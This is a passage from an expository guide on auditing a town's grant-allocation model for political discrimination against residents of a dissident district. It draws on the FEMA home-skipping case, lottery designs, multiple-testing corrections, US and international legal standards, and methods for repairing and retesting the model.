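The town's rules define need by the condition of the roof. Suppose a tenants' campaign in District N argues that damp walls should count too. Surveyors agree on every measurement. Judged by roofs alone, 25 percent of the district's households are in high need, compared with 75 percent elsewhere. If damp counts as well, the share is 75 percent in both areas.

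Need explains the whole 8.2-point gap under the office's definition, which makes this version A, but none of it under the campaign's. Further measurement cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the grant is for. The auditor can publish the gap under both definitions and check whether the office dropped damp from the rules after the campaign began. If the rules never included damp, the records may not show whether the office left it out to save money or to avoid helping its critics.

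Kilbertus and colleagues describe two starting points for such disputes. On the "skeptic" view, every influence of the protected trait on a decision is suspect until someone justifies it, so the office would have to defend its definition. On the "benevolent" view, an influence is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, so the campaign would have to show that the definition is a proxy for dissent. An auditor should say which view a report takes, since the same facts can lead to opposite conclusions.

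The United States publishes criteria for disaster aid, but the president makes the final decision. According to an Associated Press analysis in WTOP News' *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid and denying Democratic states* (2026), President Trump in his second term has approved more than three-quarters of requests from states that voted for him in 2024 and less than half of those from other states. President Obama's approval rate in his second term was the same for states that had voted for and against him. In his first term, Trump approved a larger share of requests from states that had opposed him than from states that had supported him.

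These rates don't adjust for the severity of each disaster. Maryland's case is closer to a comparison at equal need. WTOP News' *Trump gives disaster declarations to Alaska and others but denies Illinois, Vermont* (2025) reports that the state estimated the damage from floods in May 2025 at $33.7 million, more than three times its threshold for federal help, and was refused twice. The White House said that it was reviewing requests more thoroughly and that federal money should supplement state spending on disasters, not replace it.

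Maryland qualified if need means damage above the threshold, but the president could argue that it did not if need means damage a state can't afford to repair. A president who sincerely held this stricter view could have sent the same refusal as one who was punishing the state. To find evidence that the view was sincere, the auditor would check whether the president also applied it to states that had voted for the president.

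### Helping people who resist inspection costs more

Suppose a surveyor can inspect six homes a day where everyone opens the door, but only three in District N, where half the residents don't. With the same number of working days, the district gets half as many inspections, and grants there fall too. Each inspection there really does take more surveyor time, and that time is spent providing the service rather than answering complaints. But residents may refuse entry because earlier surveyors reported their political posters. Surveyors who dislike the district could also write "no access" without knocking.

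The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) records had this ambiguity after two hurricanes hit Florida in 2024. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs* (2026), crews offering help door to door canvassed 744,288 homes and other sites, and made no contact at 555,374 locations for reasons such as private-property signs or safety concerns. An inspector general found that one crew had skipped 11 homes because they displayed signs supporting Trump, then the opposition candidate for president.

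The Daily Wire quotes the inspector general's finding that workers had filed these homes under ordinary categories such as "Private Property". An auditor who saw only the categories could not have told these homes apart from ones that crews had good reason to avoid. But the workers had also written Trump's name in the notes for all 11.

The crew's supervisor, whom FEMA fired, said her team avoided a home only if it had both a Trump sign and some indication of hostility, such as a threat to shoot trespassers. This could have been a legitimate reason, since a former official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most of the safety problems canvassers faced involved guns. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that the supervisor had messaged her team "Avoid homes advertising Trump", and that the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates political activity by federal employees, found no actual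 safety concerns with those homes.

The inspector general could not determine whether crews had done the same in other disasters. Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (2026) reports that the inspector general's office requested the records in March 2025, but the contractor shut down the system that September because the homeland security secretary hadn't acted on a request to fund it. FEMA said it would need a new contract to restore the data, so it may still be possible to find out.

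Independent surveyors could test the claim about access in the town by visiting the same homes. If most residents let them in, people are resisting the office rather than inspection itself. That still wouldn't show whether the office had given them good reason to resist, or how many would let in inspectors from an office that had always treated them fairly.

### How a designer could exploit the ambiguity

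Someone who wanted to harm dissidents without leaving evidence could choose a measure of need that outsiders can't check, such as a surveyor's overall impression, which is easier to bias than photographs or moisture readings. Broad codes such as "no access" would hide the reasons for individual decisions, and a short retention period would remove notes that might reveal them. Penalising an entire estate would leave no politically quiet neighbours to compare with the dissidents.

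Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that a decision-maker may deliberately adopt a less effective policy to pursue a prejudiced aim. If an office uses a poor measure of need when a better one is available at a similar price, that is reason to ask further questions, but it isn't proof of prejudice, because offices also choose bad measures through habit or lack of skill.

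Poor records alone don't prove a cover-up. In the FEMA case, the notes that made the agency look bad also provided the evidence against the crew, and the system later closed over a funding request. But an allocator's owners control what it stores, so an auditor should not treat missing records as evidence that the owners acted fairly.

### When legitimate differences look like persecution

Critics can also exploit ambiguity by calling every difference political. KION, a local television station, describes a separate investigation into whether FEMA workers had recorded disaster survivors' political views. Among tens of thousands of cases, the investigation found roughly 100 field reports that did so. Most mentioned signs about guns, which the investigators classed as political, though sources said workers often noted these signs for safety. The investigation did not show that anyone had been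 denied aid because of the notes, but the homeland security secretary presented it as proof of widespread discrimination.

False accusations can move help away from people who need it. Suppose the town is fair, as in version A, but public pressure forces it to approve 78 percent of applications in every district. District N would gain 1,800 grants. The allocator had refused only 250 households in high need there, so at least 1,550 of the new grants would go to households in low need. Officials might also approve applications from known critics to avoid trouble, which would penalise people who had stayed quiet.

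### Designs that create evidence in advance

A town can make later audits easier by awarding some grants by lottery. The office funds the neediest households, refuses those with little need, and draws lots among those close to the cut-off. Suppose 4,000 households, 400 of them in District N, enter a draw for 2,000 grants. Households in District N should win about 200, and in 95 percent of fair draws they would win between 181 and 219. If they won only 150, the auditor would have strong evidence of tampering without knowing anyone's politics.

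Lotteries can also help estimate how much need past deprivation created. When a lottery decides among applicants near the cut-off, winners and losers differ only by chance, so comparing their roofs five years later would show how much a refusal worsens a roof near the cut-off. The comparison would not show how much past refusals worsened roofs, or how much a refusal worsens roofs in much better or worse condition.

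The drawback is that some households lose to slightly less needy neighbours. If the draw covers need scores from 0.48 to 0.52, no losing household can score more than 0.04 above a winning one. The drawback would be much greater in a lottery among all applicants. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds that giving help to the people at highest risk tends to produce more welfare than distributing it at random.

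An auditor could borrow methods that researchers designed to measure how well social programmes work, which combine targeting by need with random assignment. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) reports that a partly random system can often achieve 90 percent of the best possible targeting of high-need people, while needing less than twice as many people as a fully randomised trial to measure the programme's average effect. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) adapts the idea to waiting lists by assigning new applicants at random to faster or slower queues, based on their assessed risk. It illustrates the method with data from an American housing programme.

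A lottery offers no protection if biased surveyors decide who enters it. In version C, they could rate needy households in District N too low to reach the draw. The town also needs *independent need assessment*, by people whom the office can't appoint, dismiss or overrule. If an inspection costs $100, inspecting all 100,000 applicants would cost $10 million, as much as 2,000 grants of $5,000. Checking a random 1 percent would cost as much as 20 grants and include about 100 households in District N, enough to distinguish version A from version C. Either way, more strangers would visit people's homes, and the assessors might have their own biases.

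*Staggered introduction* means applying a new feature or procedure to some cases before others, in random order. Suppose the office starts replacing site visits with a quick visual check, at first for a random half of the applications in each district. If surveyors record high need in 75 percent of the District N homes they visit and 25 percent of those they check visually, the new method is responsible, because the roofs in the two halves should be alike. Staggering can also create overlap on the estate with iron pipes. If the town replaces the pipes street by street in random order, some protesters will soon have modern pipes. If those protesters still wait 12 weeks for ordinary repairs, iron pipes can't be the reason.

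This design delays improvements for some people and temporarily treats similar households differently. The office also has to run two procedures at once, and it could behave well during the trial and change the settings afterwards. To test features that the allocator has always used, the office would have to remove them from a random half of cases.

*Fixed entitlements* leave the allocator almost nothing to decide. If every household receives the same sum, an auditor only has to look for people who didn't get it. The town now spends $390 million on 78,000 grants of $5,000. With the same budget, it could pay each of the 100,000 applicants $3,900, which would be too little for some badly damaged roofs and unnecessary for sound ones. Paying everyone $5,000 would cost another $110 million. A fixed payment would avoid the dispute over whether damp counts as need, but only by ignoring differences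 in need.

FEMA made a more limited change of this kind. It told the inspector general that it no longer runs door-to-door outreach and now helps people at fixed locations, so crews can't choose which homes to skip. But people who are ill or have no transport may struggle to reach these locations. State and local officials still choose the sites, so an auditor would need to check whether there are fewer in districts that oppose those officials.

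## Deciding what the evidence warrants and repairing the system

The last step of an audit is to decide what the results support and what should change. By then the auditor may have a test of the model, a comparison of what dissidents and others receive, a survey of need, and a comparison of treatment before and after a protest. Since these measure different things, their results can conflict without any of them being wrong.

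### Results that disagree

In this table, "proxy use" means use of a proxy that the published rules don't allow. Roof condition doesn't count, even if dissidents happen to have better roofs.

| Pattern | How it could arise | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy use without disparity | The model penalises District N, but a bonus for something else happens to favour dissidents by the same amount | Making the owners justify the feature or remove it, since dissidents in District N still lose grants |
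| Disparity without proxy use | Roofs in District N are better (version A), or surveyors underrate the damage (version C) | An independent survey of need, but no finding of targeting yet |
| Both | The allocator refuses needy households because they live in District N (version B) | A finding that the proxy harms dissidents, if need doesn't explain the gap |
| Worse treatment after dissent | An officer punishes a marcher, or a model reacts to a new complaint | A finding that the act changed the treatment, if the allocator knew of it and service wasn't already worsening |

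When proxy use and a disparity occur together, the auditor should check whether the proxy's effect is large enough to explain the gap. A 20-point penalty on District N accounts for all of the town's 8.2-point gap. A 6-point penalty, as in the matched applications, accounts for only 2.4 points, so the auditor would have to look for another cause of the remaining 5.8.

An inconclusive result doesn't contradict a clear one. The comparison of 200 protesters with 200 others had a confidence interval from −21 to +3 points, which is compatible with a heavy penalty and with none, so it doesn't cancel out the result from the matched applications. Agreement between two tests can also mislead if both use the same list of petitioners, since any bias in the list affects both.

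How much evidence the auditor needs depends on the action it will be used to support. Removing a district code that nobody can justify is easy and reversible, so evidence of proxy use is enough. Moving grants between districts also requires evidence about need. Disciplining an official requires evidence of what that official knew and did.

### Testing many features and reporting one

An auditor who tests enough features will find one that seems to matter. Suppose the allocator ignores all 50 features on a list, and the auditor tests each with its own set of matched applications at the 5 percent significance level. On average, 2.5 features will appear to affect decisions, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 percent. A report that mentioned only the feature with the strongest apparent effect would look convincing, even though the allocator ignores that feature.

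The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 features, the threshold becomes 0.1 percent, and McNemar's statistic has to exceed 10.8 instead of 3.84. The town's split of 45 to 15 gave a statistic of 15, so it would still be significant. A split of 40 to 20 gives 6.7, which would be significant as a single test but not as one of 50. The stricter threshold roughly doubles the number of applications needed to detect a real effect.

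The auditor can also treat the first round as a search and retest only the flagged features on new applications. If none of the 50 features mattered, an average of 0.125 would be flagged in both rounds. Either way, the report should list every feature the auditor tested, including those that showed no effect.

### Who must prove what

Even with a clear result, a case can succeed or fail in court depending on the legal standard. Suppose an optimiser in version B has learned that applicants in District N make more complaints, and now refuses more of their applications. Nobody at the town hall intended this or knew about it.

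An *intent standard* requires proof that someone meant to harm the group. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants charged with selling crack cocaine claimed that federal prosecutors had singled them out because they were Black. They offered a list of the 24 similar cases that the federal public defender's office had closed in 1991, all with Black defendants. The U.S. Supreme Court held that even to see the government's files, they needed some evidence that prosecutors had spared people of other races in a similar situation. To win, they would have had to prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. In a later death-penalty case, the Court repeated that a defendant needs some evidence of both just to get the files.

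The U.S. Supreme Court had already applied this standard to political objectors in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). An estimated 674,000 young men had failed to register for possible military service. The government prosecuted only those who had reported themselves or been reported by others, and who still refused to register after warnings. Self-reporting worked much like a proxy for dissent, since men who wrote to officials about their refusal were often protesting. The Justice Department had predicted in a memo that those prosecuted would tend to be vocal opponents or religious and moral objectors. The court upheld the policy, finding that the government had treated all reported men alike. Knowing that a policy would harm a group was not enough to show a discriminatory purpose. The government had to have chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of" that harm, not merely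 "in spite of" it.

Wayte had broken the law, and courts are especially reluctant to second-guess prosecutors. But the court took its definition of purpose from ordinary equal protection law, so a claim against the town's allocator would probably fail too. An audit could change that for later years by showing the owners what the model does. Keeping the model because it holds back critics would then meet the definition, while keeping it to save money, despite that effect, would not.

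Under a *shifting burden*, the claimant proves part of the case and the other side then has to answer. In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), Doyle, a teacher, had phoned a radio station about his school's new dress code for teachers. The school board declined to rehire him, citing the call and obscene gestures he had made to students. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Doyle had to show that his protected speech was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The board then had to show that, more likely than not, it would have made the same decision without the call. Without this second step, the court reasoned, a teacher with a poor record could make his job safer by saying something controversial. It sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

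The second step is unusually easy to check for an allocator, because the town can rerun the decision. One household described earlier scored 0.3 after a complaint and 0.4 without it. The cut-off was 0.35, so the household would have received the grant without the complaint. If a complaint had lowered another household's score from 0.3 to 0.2, the town could show that it would have refused that household anyway.

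The test works less well for a penalty based on address. Living in District N isn't speech, and a court might doubt that a statistical pattern can be a motive. Even if the court accepted the claim, many claimants would lose because the allocator would have refused them anyway. It refuses 400 dissident households in the district, and it would still refuse about 200 at the 80 percent approval rate used elsewhere.

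Under an *effects standard*, a system can discriminate without anyone intending it to. CESCR defines discrimination under the covenant on economic and social rights as differential treatment on a forbidden ground, such as political opinion, that has the "intention or effect" of impairing those rights. The state can defend the difference with a reasonable and objective justification, which requires a legitimate aim and a measure that is proportionate to it, both in itself and in its effects. A shortage of money doesn't justify the difference unless the state has made every effort to use the resources it has.

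This standard covers the learned proxy in version B. Staff might save time by avoiding a district that complains, but a 25-point penalty on households with badly damaged roofs is hard to call proportionate. In version A, the town could justify the same 8.2-point gap by pointing to the condition of the roofs. The standard's main weakness is enforcement, because the committee's general comments guide interpretation of the covenant but don't bind courts as a judgment would, and the United States has never ratified the covenant.

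Direct discrimination under European Union law also requires no intent. According to Weerts and colleagues, it can arise from a criterion alone, and the defendant can almost never justify it. But the criterion must be inextricably linked to the protected trait, which an address in District N is not.

### Where to put the burden

The best argument for making the allocator prove its case is that it has the evidence. CESCR says the burden of proof should rest on the authorities when they alone know the relevant facts. The rule in Armstrong can prevent a claimant from proceeding, because the claimant can't see the files that would show how the government treated comparable people.

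Access to evidence seems to matter. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Claimants with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and pursue. The coding may also exaggerate the difference. One researcher did all of it, and in borderline cases counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to do that.

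There is also an argument from democracy. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) builds on the legal scholar John Hart Ely's view that courts should intervene when people in power block the channels of political change or when a majority systematically neglects a minority. The paper applies this view to AI systems that disadvantage minorities. It arguably applies even better to dissidents, who can't rely on the officials they criticise to protect them.

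One objection is that an honest allocator may be unable to prove its innocence. The office in the iron-pipes example couldn't, even if every delay was genuine. If it loses every such case, it may start approving known critics to avoid trouble. In Armstrong, the court worried that searching for records would take staff away from their work and reveal the government's strategy. A housing office could object that applicants would use details of its formula to cheat.

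Requiring an allocator to prove that it treats dissidents fairly gives it a reason to identify them, which is a further danger specific to political discrimination.

A reasonable compromise is to ask claimants for modest initial evidence, such as a gap in outcomes between matched applications, and then require the allocator to explain it. The allocator should have to supply records and reruns, while an independent body holds any labels. To help claimants gather the initial evidence, Stewart proposes a right to submit changed versions of their own application and see whether the result changes, without seeing the model's code. A household in District N could then replace its address and find out within minutes how much the address counts against it.

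A claimant can sometimes win without proving discrimination. Katyal describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began using a secret algorithm. A court ruled for her because the contractor didn't disclose what the algorithm considered or give reasons specific to her, which created an unacceptable risk of arbitrary decisions.

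### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even a justified policy may be unnecessary if another would achieve the same goal with less harm. Fagan gives the example of a bank whose model predicts default from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. Both predict default only because they indicate divorce. A statistician finds that military service, which in this example is unrelated to marital status, predicts default just as well. The bank should use military service instead.

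When two tools predict equally well, as they do here, Fagan prefers the one with less proxy power. Where choosing it would reduce accuracy, he suggests that lawmakers gradually develop caps on how much proxy power a model may have. A cap that protects dissidents would have to account for their small numbers. District N's association with dissent was only 0.026, so a cap designed for large groups would probably allow it.

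In the town, the search could begin with candidates such as a model without the district code, one that uses a wind zone in its place, and one that predicts roof damage instead of handling costs. The hospital researchers similarly trained models to predict illness instead of spending. The auditor should measure accuracy against an independent survey of roofs rather than past decisions, because those decisions may be biased.

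Searching through many models creates the same problem as testing many features. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true gap of 8.2 points, and the auditor measures each one on a separate random sample of 200 dissident households. The standard error is about 3.3 points, so the best of the 100 would, on average, appear to have no gap by luck. Using the same households for every candidate reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The auditor should therefore check the chosen model on households not used in the search.

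A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no alternative exists, and Fagan asks when a defendant should be allowed to stop looking. One answer is to agree in advance on the candidates and the amount of work. He doubts that defendants can be trusted to search thoroughly, and thinks claimants are better placed to find discrimination if they can get data for testing. An outside auditor with a copy of the allocator could do the same job.

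### Ways to repair the model

Dropping a feature is the easiest repair to explain and verify. It works if the feature has no legitimate use and nothing else in the data can replace it, but not if the penalty has already entered another field, as with the hasty inspections described earlier.

Removing a flagged component, as Datta and colleagues do in their repair step, is more precise. The town could replace the part of the model that penalises District N with a constant and keep the part that uses location to estimate storm damage. This repair requires access to the code and may leave a weaker version of the proxy in place.

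Changing the objective removes the benefit of using a proxy. If District N does badly because the allocator minimises complaints, deleting complaints from the objective addresses every feature that predicts them, including ones the auditor never tested. But the owners have to give up a goal they chose, and perhaps pay for more staff to answer complaints.

Constraining outcomes means requiring certain results, such as equal approval rates in every district, however the model produces them. This works even when nobody understands the model. But equal results are fair only if need is equal too. A constraint on dissidents' own approval rate would require the allocator to know who they are, so it is safer to set the constraint by district.

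### The repair in the town

With money for 78,000 grants, the town can close the gap in every version by approving 78 percent of applications everywhere. As in the earlier rerun, this moves 1,800 grants into District N from the rest of the town.

Whether this is an improvement depends on who gains and who loses. Suppose the 1,800 extra grants in District N go to the neediest households the allocator had refused, and the 1,800 grants cut elsewhere come from households with low need.

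| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| High-need households refused in District N before the repair | 250 | 2,625 |
| Extra grants to high-need households there | 250 | 1,800 |
| Extra grants to low-need households there | 1,550 | 0 |
| Approval after the repair, low need, District N | 71% | 45% |
| Approval after the repair, low need, elsewhere | 42% | 42% |

The repair is right in version B, where it moves 1,800 grants from low-need to high-need households and makes approval rates at equal need nearly the same in both areas. In version A, the repair creates unfairness that did not exist before. Low-need households in District N become 29 percentage points more likely to get a grant than low-need households elsewhere, while 6,750 high-need households elsewhere still get no grant.

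It would be worse to spread the cuts evenly over everyone elsewhere who would have received a grant, because about 1,520 of the 1,800 households that lost out would then be in high need. In version A, most of their grants would go to people with sounder roofs. Even in version B, nearly all of the benefit to needy households in District N would come at the expense of needy households elsewhere.

A better constraint is equal approval at equal need. It would change nothing in version A, and in version B it would produce almost the same result as the table. The town has to know which version it is in, but 50 inspections in District N at $100 each would cost $5,000, as much as one grant. In version C, the constraint would have no effect until independent surveyors corrected the need ratings.

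The town could also raise District N's approval rate to 80 percent without taking grants from anyone. This would require 2,000 more grants, or $10 million. That is a lot of money for a town, but spending it might be easier to defend in public than telling 1,800 households elsewhere that they have lost their grants.

None of this helps the people the allocator refused last year. CESCR lists compensation, restitution and guarantees of non-repetition among the remedies states should provide. In version B, the town could rerun last year's applications through the repaired model and offer grants to the households that would now succeed. The town wouldn't need to ask which households are dissidents, because the dissidents' neighbours lost grants for the same reason.

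### Retesting after every retraining

A model that has lost one proxy can learn another the next time the town trains it. Suppose the town deletes the district code but leaves the compliance-cost objective in place. The records also include each household's water-meter zone, and one zone covers 90 percent of District N and nowhere else. If the retrained model puts the same 20-point penalty on that zone, the gap becomes

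0.20 × (0.450 − 0.083) = 0.073

or 7.3 points. The repair would have removed less than a point of the original 8.2, and an auditor who only checked that the district code was gone would report success. Yeom and colleagues' crime data had many such substitutes.

A model therefore needs a new test whenever it is retrained or starts to receive data from a new source. The auditor can reuse the matched applications, but should keep some of them secret and write new ones each time, because the owners could adjust the model to pass a test they have seen. The test should also measure results, since CESCR requires states to monitor both the steps they take against discrimination and what those steps achieve.

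Frequent tests bring back the problem of false alarms. If the town retrained a fair allocator every month and tested each version at the 5 percent level, at least one test would wrongly indicate bias in 46 percent of years. After a failed test, the town should first run a second one with new applications. Meanwhile, it can go back to the last version that passed, if it has kept a copy.
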